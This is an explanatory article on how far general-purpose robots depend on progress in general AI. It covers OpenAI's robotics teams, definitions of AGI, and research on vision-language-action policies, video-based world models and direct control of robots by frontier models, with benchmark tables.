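# How far progress in general-purpose robots depends on progress in general AI

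## The question and the terms it uses

General-purpose robots are machines that can do many kinds of physical work, such as clearing a table, sorting parcels or putting up a shelf, in places that nobody has arranged for them. Robots have worked in factories for decades, nearly always at one repeated job, while AI systems that handle text, images and code have improved very fast since about 2020. Many forecasters of advanced AI assume that capable robots will soon follow once AI systems match people at thinking. How far this is true depends on what robots get from general AI and what they have to get elsewhere. It also depends heavily on what the forecaster means by general AI.

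Since 2020, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has closed its robotics team, built a new one, and then dissolved the new one, acting each time on a different view of how far progress in general-purpose robots depends on progress in general AI.

### OpenAI's reversals

The first team's best-known work was a five-fingered robot hand that learned to unscramble a Rubik's cube. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021), the AI model behind the hand had 13,000 years of cumulative experience, and the best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. It could also recover from setbacks such as having its fingers tied together. OpenAI gave up the work in October 2020.

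Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, explained why the next year on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*. His team had expected to get very far with data that the robots generated themselves and with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Language models, meanwhile, were first trained to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and could then do many tasks straight away. Zaremba reckoned that pretraining supplied "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no data of that kind. He said OpenAI would probably have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. But its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, and robotics looked like a slower way to reach it.

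Zaremba also described two developments that might restart progress in robotics. One was a natural way to collect a lot of robot data. The other was a video model as powerful as the text models of the time, though he expected it to need far more computing power and to be hard to run in real time.

OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), which summarises a Forbes report from that May, said the new group was about two months old. The company had also just become a partner of Figure, a start-up that builds humanoid robots. Other accounts date the return later. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* says the rebuilding began in January 2025, and TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) says a humanoid laboratory opened in February 2025, the month the Figure partnership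 ended. The dates probably mark stages of one effort, in which OpenAI hired people first and opened its own laboratory later. By January 2026, according to TMTPost's sources, the laboratory had roughly 100 people collecting data, and its workers were training a robotic arm to do household chores. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the team had grown out of the company's research programme on simulating the world, which also included the makers of the video generator Sora. OpenAI was therefore trying both of Zaremba's remedies by then.

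*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), published in Fortune on 13 November 2026, reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group and its hardware and applied robotics staff into the organisation that builds its products. A spokesperson told Shao that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had still expected to build on models like Sora. The company changed its mind because, according to the spokesperson, its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since turned out to be able to run robots directly.

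The reorganisation is decent evidence of which models OpenAI now expects to control robots, but much weaker evidence that progress in general AI will produce capable robots without separate work on robotics. A company that believed this would have little need for hardware engineers, yet OpenAI kept its own, and Altman still hopes to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027. OpenAI may also have folded the team to save money, whatever it believed about robots. It had reported operating losses of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and was under pressure to cut costs. Altman had already told staff to drop "side quests", and Sora was among the projects cut.

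Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem", just another application of general intelligence, like coding or legal work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the start-up Walden Robotics, pointed out that robotics companies already have robots working in places like factories, and that the AI laboratories lack both that experience and the data it yields. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, which trains general models for robots, doubted that anyone could yet say whether a current model would dominate robotics in the long run. Tedrake and Florence both have companies that stand to lose if OpenAI is right, though that does not make Tedrake's point about data less true.

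### Robots, policies and general models

A generalist robot can do many different physical tasks in places that weren't set up for it, without being reprogrammed for each task. An ordinary industrial robot, by contrast, is programmed for a specific task. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm may be faster and steadier than any human welder, but it can't weld a different kind of joint until an engineer programs it to. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, defines the field's goal in much the same way and judges it to be a long way off.

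The definition leaves much open. Suppose a robot can fold laundry, load a dishwasher and carry boxes in any house, but fails three times in ten. Some people would call it a generalist robot, and others would say it is too unreliable to count. Anyone who wants to test a claim about generalist robots has to list the tasks, choose places the robot has not encountered before, and set a required success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Forecasters seldom do this, so two of them can expect the same machines and still disagree by years about when generalist robots will arrive.

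A robot policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that controls a robot's movements. It repeatedly takes in what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes the force on its fingers) and outputs the next movements until the task is finished. A general model is a large AI model trained for many purposes rather than for robots in particular, such as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. Better general models can help robots in several ways. Engineers can build a policy on top of a pretrained model, let a general model choose the movements directly without a separate policy, or use AI systems to do robotics research. Some of these approaches could succeed while others fail.

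### What counts as AGI

The term AGI has never had one settled meaning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, trace its first use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001. An early definition could leave it unclear whether "any operation" includes physical work such as plumbing, but that matters a great deal when asking how far progress in robots depends on progress in AI.

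Some definitions of AGI include physical work. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-standing question on when the first general AI system will arrive, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria. A single unified system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, do well on a broad test of knowledge, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. A system that can't do the assembly isn't AGI by these criteria, so the claim that AGI will bring capable robots is partly true by definition.

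Even under the physical definition of AGI, the step from AGI to generalist robots is only partly a matter of wording. The Metaculus criteria require one demonstration, which would not show how often the robot fails on other days. Developers may equip the system with "appropriate actuators", meaning whatever arms and hands the job requires, so the criteria presuppose suitable hardware. Developers can also place the kit on a bench they have prepared. A system could therefore meet the criteria and still perform very badly in an unfamiliar kitchen.

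Other definitions of AGI leave out physical skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten components, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57%. The definition excludes motor skills and touch so that the score measures the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. The tests closest to manual skill measure reaction time and control of a mouse pointer. An AI could therefore score 100% even if no robots existed, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

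DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023 likewise grades systems on cognitive tasks and does not require physical ones. The later framework by Burnell and colleagues is harder to classify. It also covers only cognitive abilities, but one of its ten faculties is the production of outputs, which includes motor movements as well as speech and text. An AI would presumably lose marks for being unable to work out how an arm should move, but not for lacking an arm. Burnell and colleagues also treat response speed as somewhat separate from cognition, since it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. That separation is awkward for robotics, because a robot has to respond quickly to do something like catch a falling cup.

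"AGI" without qualification is best taken here to refer to cognitive ability alone, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. That sense is more useful for this question because it makes the claim that capable robots will follow AGI an empirical one, which could turn out to be false.

Forecasters do not always give later dates when the definition includes a robot. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026, shows an estimate of September 2032, with the model car still among the criteria. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 for a definition with no physical work, from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The gap is mostly due to the other requirements. LEAP's definition requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks,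 at no more than five times the human cost, which is far harder than succeeding once with a model car and a few exams. Different people also answered the two questions. The difference between the two dates therefore doesn't show how long robots will take.

### Three claims in one

In an exchange about this assumption on the blog Second Thoughts, a commenter asked how plausible it was that highly capable robots would arrive within a few years of AI handling most knowledge work, and noted that industries that depend on physical labour make up more than a quarter of US GDP. The writer replied that robot software was already improving quickly through the methods that had worked for language models. The writer also expected AI good enough for most knowledge work to speed up the development of that software, and perhaps of the hardware, and investors to spend heavily once the goal looked close,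 but conceded that all this was "handwaving".

The grounds are sensible ones. But they are grounds for expecting robots to come sooner, and the conclusion was that they would come within a few years. It helps to state separately the claims that people run together here:

- Necessity: nobody will build a generalist robot before AI reaches AGI.
- Sufficiency: once AI reaches AGI, generalist robots will follow within some stated time, without a separate breakthrough in robotics.
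- Acceleration: progress in general AI brings generalist robots sooner than they would otherwise have come.

One robot would be enough to disprove the necessity claim if it did a wide range of housework or warehouse work in unfamiliar buildings while running on software that plainly falls short of people at law, mathematics or management. Such a robot is not absurd on its face, since a sheepdog can manage a flock on ground it has never seen without being able to read a contract. A milder claim is that generalist robots need general *models*, even if those models are well short of AGI. To test this, researchers could train two policies on the same robot data, one starting from a pretrained model and the other from scratch, and compare them on objects and rooms that are new to both.

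The claim that AGI is sufficient for general-purpose robots needs a deadline to be testable. An AGI could do research, and given unlimited time it might invent whatever robots lacked, so without a deadline the claim could never be proved false. The claim that AGI would be sufficient immediately is easy to test. Researchers could connect a system that meets a cognitive definition of AGI to existing robots, then have a person control the same robots remotely (teleoperation), using the same cameras for the same tasks. If the person succeeds where the AI fails, general intelligence was not enough even to control the robots. If both fail, the problem is more likely to be the hands, the sensors or the remote link, and a more intelligent controller may not help much.

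Arguably, the world has already run a rough version of this trial. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Two months later, ChinaTalk's reporters toured the exhibition hall in Austin and took the title of their article from what they saw there. If Brockman is right, generalist robots do not appear as soon as AGI does; if he is wrong, the trial has not yet begun. In either case, we cannot yet tell whether generalist robots would follow AGI after a delay of several years.

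The sufficiency claim is about whether generalist robots would exist, not how many there would be. A few dozen robots could meet the definition of a generalist and change nothing in the economy. An unnamed roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that solving the "generalized robot brain" would get one only about 20% of the way to making any actual impact on the world. This has some force against the sufficiency claim, but the figure is one person's guess, and it concerns impact, which requires factories, customers and repair shops as well as a working robot.

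Acceleration is the hardest of the claims to measure, though it is the easiest to believe. A first test is to keep the robot, the robot data and the tasks fixed, put in a better general model, and see whether the success rate rises. A rise would show that general AI helps, but not how far robots depend on it, because the same money spent on more robot data or better hands might have helped as much or more. Measuring dependence requires comparing the two kinds of spending, which few experimenters do. The first ground in the Second Thoughts reply illustrates the difficulty. Robot software and language models may both be improving because both use the same kind of neural network and ever larger datasets, in which case they would improve together even if neither helped the other.

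Someone can accept acceleration and reject the other two claims without any inconsistency. OpenAI's reorganisation makes sense on acceleration alone.

### Moravec's paradox

The long-standing reason to doubt that progress in general AI is sufficient for general-purpose robots is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in the 1980s. Computers can easily do much that people find hard, such as playing board games or doing well on intelligence tests, but it is very hard to make them see, walk and handle things as a small child does without effort. Lukas Biewald, who interviewed Zaremba for the Weights & Biases podcast, said that in his experience picking up an arbitrary object feels entirely natural, but getting a robot to do it seemed harder than almost anything else.

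Moravec's own explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built the resulting skills into large parts of the brain that work below awareness. On this view, abstract reasoning feels difficult only because humans started doing it recently. If that is right, success at reasoning is a poor guide to success at movement, and AI could reach AGI in the cognitive sense with most of the work on robots still to be done.

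Zaremba's account of 2020 suggests a second explanation, which is compatible with the first but has different consequences. People have written down an enormous amount of what they think but recorded almost nothing of what their muscles do, so machines learned what there was data for. If the gap is partly due to this difference in data, it could close if companies collected enough robot data, or if what a model learns from text and video carried over to movement. Astra's performance on robots it was not built for is some evidence that this learning does carry over. The paradox describes only which problems had been solved so far, so it does not limit which will be solved next.

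### Whether AGI needs a body

Some people hold the reverse view, that AI cannot become fully general until it has a body to act with. OpenAI's second robotics team worked partly in this spirit. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* quotes the team's job advertisements, which spoke of pushing toward "AGI-level intelligence". *Разработват човекоподобни роботи с изкуствен интелект*, a summary of a Wired report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, gives the reasoning. To control a body, a system has to perceive, plan, move and communicate all at once in changing surroundings, so a robot is a demanding test of intelligence, and its interactions with the world produce training data that exists nowhere else. Both points may well be true, but they show only that a body is useful for reaching AGI, not that it is necessary. The record since 2020 also counts against necessity. OpenAI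 put robots aside to reach AGI faster, and it now wants to run robots with the general models that resulted. A defender can reply that these models still lack something that can be learned only with a body, and that the cognitive tests are too narrow to detect the gap. To support that reply, the defender would have to name an ability outside robotics that models without bodies keep failing to acquire as they improve in everything else.

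## Language and vision models built into robot policies

Most current attempts to use general AI in a robot start from a model already trained on images and text, much of it from the web. This is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about what a picture shows. Engineers train it further on recordings of robots at work to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They call the pretrained model inside such a policy its backbone.

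### RT-2: movements written as text

Google DeepMind built the first model called a VLA in 2023. A VLM reads and writes tokens, which are word fragments and other small units, so *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) wrote robot movements as tokens too. Each command to the robot arm had eight parts: whether to stop, how far to shift the gripper along each of three axes, how far to turn it about each axis, and how far to open it. *RT-2* divided the range of every part except the stop signal into 256 equal steps, so that each command became eight whole numbers. One of the two kinds of VLM it used already had a token for each number. In the other, it reassigned the 256 rarest tokens to represent the numbers.

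Each training example paired a camera image and a question (what action should the robot take to pick up the can?) with the numbers for the movement the robot had made at that moment in a human-guided demonstration. The model learned to predict those numbers as it had earlier learned to predict words. Brohan and colleagues kept the original web data in the mix, as between a third and a half of the training examples, so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them. When the finished policy controlled the robot, it could choose only among the action tokens. After each choice, the arm moved a few inches, and the model received a new camera image and the same question. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a simple task might take dozens of these rounds.

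### What the web supplied

In RT-2's best-known test, the researchers put a Coke can on a counter with photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg, and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". Google DeepMind (2023) listed this among the skills that were absent from the robot data and needed knowledge from the web. The backbone had learned to link the name to a face from its web training, so the policy could find the right photograph. The policy learned the movement from the robot data, where carrying one object to another was one of the few skills demonstrated.

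The test works better as an illustration than as evidence. Brohan and colleagues tried three celebrity commands five times each. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), succeeded in 8 of the 15 attempts, and a 12-billion-parameter version succeeded in 5. A policy that always delivered the can to a randomly chosen photograph would also succeed about 5 times. The other tests of this kind are more convincing. When the instruction named a symbol, such as a heart or the number 3, the largest model succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 16% for RT-1, an earlier and much smaller policy with no VLM.

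Brohan and colleagues report that web training gave RT-2 no new motions, and that the policy did badly at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In one trial it found the right pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table. Pictures of pens are common on the web, but a policy has to learn from other sources how hard to push one.

Brohan and colleagues also tested whether generalist robots need general models by training policies on the same robot data with and without pretraining. On objects, backgrounds and rooms absent from the robot data, a 5-billion-parameter model succeeded 9% of the time when trained from scratch and 42% when it started from pretrained weights. This gap overstates the benefit of pretraining, because a network that large learns poorly from so little data alone. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, is a fairer baseline. It succeeded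 32% of the time in the unseen categories, about half the 62% achieved by the best RT-2 models. On familiar tasks RT-1 and RT-2 both succeeded just over 90% of the time, so pretraining helped only with unfamiliar conditions.

### π0: short bursts of continuous motion

RT-2's arm moved in jerks because the 5-billion-parameter version could issue only about five commands a second, and the largest version only one to three. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs the start-up Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that the Taylor Swift test had caused huge excitement but was "totally unimpressive" as a display of what robots could do.

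His company's first answer was a policy called $\pi_0$ (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It keeps a VLM as the backbone but uses a second network, the action expert, to generate 50 consecutive movements at once. The backbone is PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, and the action expert adds 300 million. At every layer, the action expert uses what the backbone has computed from the camera images and the instruction. It also receives the robot's joint angles.

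The action expert learns by flow matching, a method borrowed from image generators, which trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Let $A$ be a chunk of 50 movements from a demonstration, and $o$ what the robot observed at the start of it, including the instruction. Training draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as $A$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends the noise with the movement:

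$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

When $\tau$ is 0 the blend is pure noise, and when $\tau$ is 1 it is the real movement. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the observation, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, which is $A - \epsilon$. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

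(Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, but with that sign their own rule for generating movements would lead away from the data, so the sign must be a mistake.) To act, the policy starts from fresh noise, moves a tenth of the way in the predicted direction, and predicts again from there. After ten such steps, it has a chunk of movements to carry out.

People do the same task in different ways, which causes problems for the simpler approach of training the network to predict $A$ directly. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup. With flow matching, the random starting point determines which side the arm takes, and the arm then follows a path like one a demonstrator took.

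The design is also fast because the backbone processes the images and the instruction only once per chunk, and only the small action expert runs ten times. Generating a chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. On its faster robots, π0 carries out half of each chunk before processing new images, so it moves for half a second at a time without using its cameras.

After extra training on particular tasks, π0 could fold laundry from a crumpled heap and assemble boxes, whereas RT-2 had been poor at folding even a towel. π0's backbone was smaller than those of the RT-2 models that Brohan and colleagues tested on kitchen robots. The gain in dexterity must therefore have come mostly from the action expert and far more robot data, not from a better general model.

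### Whether a better backbone makes a better robot

RT-2 provided encouraging early evidence that larger vision-language models (VLMs) make better robot policies. When Brohan and colleagues increased the model from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters with the same training recipe, success on unseen objects and places rose from 44% to 63%. But this comparison covers only one family of VLMs at two sizes, and most published policies differ in so many ways at once that nobody can tell what the backbone contributed.

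*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was designed to isolate how the choice of vision-language model (VLM) affects a robot policy's performance. The researchers turned nine open VLMs into policies in the same way, adding one extra input token and a very small network that converts the model's output for that token into a sequence of movements. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters. Every policy received a single low-resolution image and had the same training settings. All the tests took place in simulation. Calvin measures the average number of tasks a policy completes in chains of five tabletop tasks, in a scene that looks different from those in training. SimplerEnv tests policies trained on recordings of a real robot, and Libero-10 consists of ten long tasks.

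| Backbone | Parameters of the whole policy (billions) | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
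| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

Kosmos-2, the smallest and oldest of the nine VLMs, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv, and the largest model did not come first on any benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then compared the robot scores with each VLM's general ability, measured by ordinary question-answering tests. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. With only nine models, the two negative correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The positive one is also somewhat uncertain, because Kosmos-2 and the PaliGemma models had results on only a few of the tests, and the researchers lowered their scores by an amount they chose themselves.

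Pretraining itself mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks from scratch, PaliGemma-1's score fell from 3.51 to 1.13 on Calvin and from 55% to 15% on SimplerEnv. But the pretrained models still needed heavy adjustment to control a robot. Each VLM has a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the rest of the network can use. When the researchers froze this encoder during robot training, PaliGemma-1 scored only 0.50 on Calvin, less than the 1.13 it scored when trained from scratch. Guiding a gripper apparently requires different details from an image than describing it does.

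Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of training VLMs on questions about robots and spatial relationships, and none made the VLM a better backbone. One of them raised a model's score on questions about robot recordings by 60%, but its Calvin score fell slightly.

Comparing one generation of the Qwen models in the table with the next, at about the same size, tests more directly whether progress in general AI helps. All three scores rose from Qwen2.5VL-3B to Qwen3VL-4B. Two rose from the 7B to the 8B model, and one was practically unchanged. Most of the gains are small, and the largest, from 47% to 58% on SimplerEnv, is based on 96 attempts with each model, so this is weak support for the view that better general models speed up robotics. All nine VLMs were also far less capable than the best general models of 2026, and the differences between them may be too small to show what a large improvement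 would do.

A comparison on real robots supports the same conclusion. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried three backbones before choosing one for their policy in *GigaBrain-0.7*.

| Backbone | Parameters of the whole policy (billions) | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2 | 3.5 | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.5 | 100% (easier version) | 92% | 0% |

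Larger backbones did not always do better, and only the smallest, PaliGemma2, folded any shirts. Ye and colleagues warn that they were choosing a configuration, not running a controlled study of size, since image resolution also differed. They typically made 10 to 20 attempts per task, so PaliGemma2 folded perhaps three to six shirts, and a difference between three and none could be luck.

In another experiment, they kept PaliGemma2 and changed only how the action expert was connected to it. When the action expert could draw on only the backbone's last layer, instead of every layer as in π0, success fell from 88% to 40% at picking fruit and from 30% to zero at folding shirts. Changing the connection hurt shirt folding as much as changing the backbone did, so Gemma 4 may have failed at shirts because the rest of the system was poorly suited to it.

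### Policies built on video models

Captions and web pages contain little about how cloth falls or how a drawer sticks, but video shows it constantly. Some researchers therefore build a policy on a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often as video. OpenAI's second robotics team began with this plan. To make such a policy, researchers train a video generator on robot recordings to predict both the next frames and the accompanying movements. The result is often called a world-action model. Some of these policies generate a video of the future before each chunk of movements, and others drop the video part after training to save time.

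Policies built on video models appear to be far ahead of VLAs on some benchmarks. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms. π0.5, a successor to π0, scored 43%, and Motus, which contains a video model, scored 89%. But Motus scored 78% without its video pretraining, so that pretraining accounts for only 11 points of the 46-point gap. On LIBERO, another benchmark, the two policies scored within a point of each other.

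Chen and colleagues also built a policy without a VLM or a video model. It has 49 million parameters, less than a sixtieth of π0's, and scored 76% on RoboTwin and 97% on LIBERO, matching π0.5 on LIBERO. It still relied on an image encoder pretrained only on photographs, and its LIBERO score dropped to 78% when the encoder was randomly initialised instead. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these benchmarks draw their test tasks from the same set as the training tasks. A policy can therefore score well without being tested on unfamiliar words or rooms, which makes the benchmarks a poor test of a VLM's main contribution and of how close anyone is to a generalist robot.

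Comparisons between VLAs and world-action models mix up several choices, which *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines separately. A policy can start from a VLM or from an image or video generator, and in either case its training can include predicting the future or leave it out. Yu, Li and colleagues first trained a policy, built on an image-editing model, to generate both the future image and the robot's movements. It scored 65% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks to make them less familiar, compared with 61% when it learned from the movements alone. The score rose to 80% when they replaced image generation with an easier task, predicting a compressed numerical summary of the future image.

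That exercise doesn't require a generator, so Yu and colleagues could use it with other backbones, and a policy built on a small Qwen VLM reached 81%. Over roughly 1,500 test tasks, the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The two policies also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that their kinds of pretraining are equally good. But it suggests that learning to predict what happens next is useful in itself, and that a VLA can benefit from it without being rebuilt around a video generator.

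A policy can also keep its VLM backbone and use the output of a separate world model. Ye and colleagues added a 5-billion-parameter world model that supplies an image of how the scene should look at the end of the current step and an estimate of whether the work is progressing. With both, success at wrapping a gift rose from 0% to 80%. The image alone raised it to 20% and the progress estimate alone to 60%, so the estimate apparently helped more than the image. Success at sorting cubes rose only from 40% to 55%. The world model started as a general video model but needed further training on robot video before it could do this.

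### Why backbones stay small, and what that costs

π0 has 3.3 billion parameters in all, at a time when the leading general models are very much larger. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma partly because a small model can respond in time to control a moving arm. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 had to run in a data centre and send its commands over a network. Producing movements in chunks relaxes the limit, since a policy that plans every half second can afford a slower backbone than one that must answer for each movement. But the longer the backbone takes, the older the image on which the robot is acting.

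A small backbone limits how well a robot policy can plan. Black and colleagues tested π0, which has a 3-billion-parameter VLM backbone, on clearing tables, setting tables and packing groceries. In one condition it received only the overall task, such as "clear the table", and in another a person gave it each step, such as "pick up the napkin". It did considerably better with the person's help, so it could often carry out steps that it had failed to choose on its own. Steps from a separate VLM also helped, though less. A smaller policy without a pretrained VLM gained nothing overall from the person's commands, because it followed language too poorly to use them.

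Developers can recover some of the lost planning ability by separating planning from movement. In GigaBrain-0.7, a VLM describes the scene in words, names the next step, and passes both to the part that moves the robot. Such a planner can run more slowly than the policy that carries out its steps, so it could in principle be a far larger general model. That model might even choose the movements itself.

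Adding a planner does less to prevent a loss of transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A planner can choose which object to pick up, but the policy still has to recognise it and reach for it in an unfamiliar room. The larger RT-2 transferred better. Robot training can also erode what a backbone has already learned. Keeping web data in the training mix raised success on unseen objects and places from 52% to 63% for the 55-billion-parameter RT-2, but only from 42% to 44% for the 5-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the smaller model had less to lose. Ye and colleagues also train the action expert on movement errors at full strength but weaken the error signal that reaches the backbone, so that the backbone adapts to the robot without losing too much of its general knowledge.

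Small backbones also make progress in VLAs depend less on progress in general AI. A new frontier model doesn't improve a policy like π0 until someone produces a small model that shares some of its strengths and also turns out to be better at control than the current backbone. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues built GigaBrain-0.7 on PaliGemma2, a 2024 model, although newer and larger models were available.

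## General models that control robots directly

If engineers connect an unmodified frontier model to a robot through software, they can switch to a better model the day it comes out, so the robot can benefit from new models sooner. The methods of connecting them differ mainly in how much of the robot's movement the model has to work out.

### Ways to connect a general model to a robot

SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, left all movement to skills that the robot had already learned, such as finding an object or picking one up. The newsletter Understanding Robots gives the example of cleaning up a spill, for which the language model would propose getting a rag and then going to the spill. The model had no camera images, so it could easily propose something impossible. SayCan therefore combined two estimates for every skill $k$. One came from the language model and measured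 how well the skill fitted the instruction $i$ as a next step. The other came from the robot's earlier practice and measured how likely the skill was to succeed in the present situation $s$. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k}\; P(k \text{ is a useful next step} \mid i)\; P(k \text{ succeeds} \mid s)$$

It then chose again, taking the finished step into account. "Pick up the rag" would score low until the robot was close to a rag. The method could handle only tasks that the robot could complete with its set of skills. Understanding Robots reports that, for many real tasks, producing the movements was a bigger bottleneck than planning.

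In Code as Policies, another early Google system, the language model writes a short program that calls ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. A program can express instructions that a list of skills cannot, such as repeating a step for every block on the table. But hand-written geometry still determines exactly where to grip, as Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) also notes that a program detects a failed movement only if it contains a check for that failure. Otherwise, it may finish normally even though the gripper is empty.

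A general model can also supervise a VLA. The VLA proposes a stretch of movement, and the general model approves, changes or replaces it. The Joint Research Team, a group that works with the Chinese AI company SenseNova, tried this with GPT-6 Astra supervising π0.5 in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Reviewing each proposal before the robot carried it out raised performance substantially, though frequent reviews were expensive.

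In direct control, a general model sends commands to the robot without an intermediate trained policy and without further training to control robots. Researchers tried this with GPT-4 in 2024 but needed separate vision models to locate the objects.

### One turn of direct control

RoboDojo is a simulation benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets a general model attempt those tasks by controlling the robot directly.

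At the start of a turn, the model receives the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, and pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist. It also receives the measured position and orientation of each gripper, the angles of the arm joints, and the number of steps left. It receives no depth measurements, so it has to estimate depth from the pictures.

The model replies by calling a function with a target position, orientation and opening width for one or both grippers. To pick up a cup, it might first send the right gripper, open and facing down, to a point ten centimetres above the cup.

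Ordinary geometry then turns the target into joint angles. Let $\theta$ be the angles of all the joints in one arm. A fixed formula $f$, which depends only on the dimensions and layout of the arm, gives the position $p$ and orientation $q$ of the gripper for any set of angles. The software has to work backwards, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and find angles for which

$$f(\theta) = (p, q)$$

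It also plans a path from the arm's current joint angles to the new ones. If it rejects the target, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message and can try again. Otherwise, the arm follows the path, the gripper opens or closes at the end, and the model receives new pictures and the distance by which the gripper missed its target. The model can make up to 100 such calls per attempt.

The software doesn't check whether the model's commands suit the task. It moves the gripper to whatever point the model specifies, even if that point is two centimetres to the side of the cup, and it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid a stack of blocks on the way. In Zhou and colleagues' GPT-GEAR framework, the model instead specifies how far to move and turn from the current pose. The Joint Research Team also had Astra choose joint angles itself, and it did worse than with gripper targets,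 presumably because a position on a table is much easier to judge from a picture than the angle of an elbow.

### Anthropic's tests before Astra

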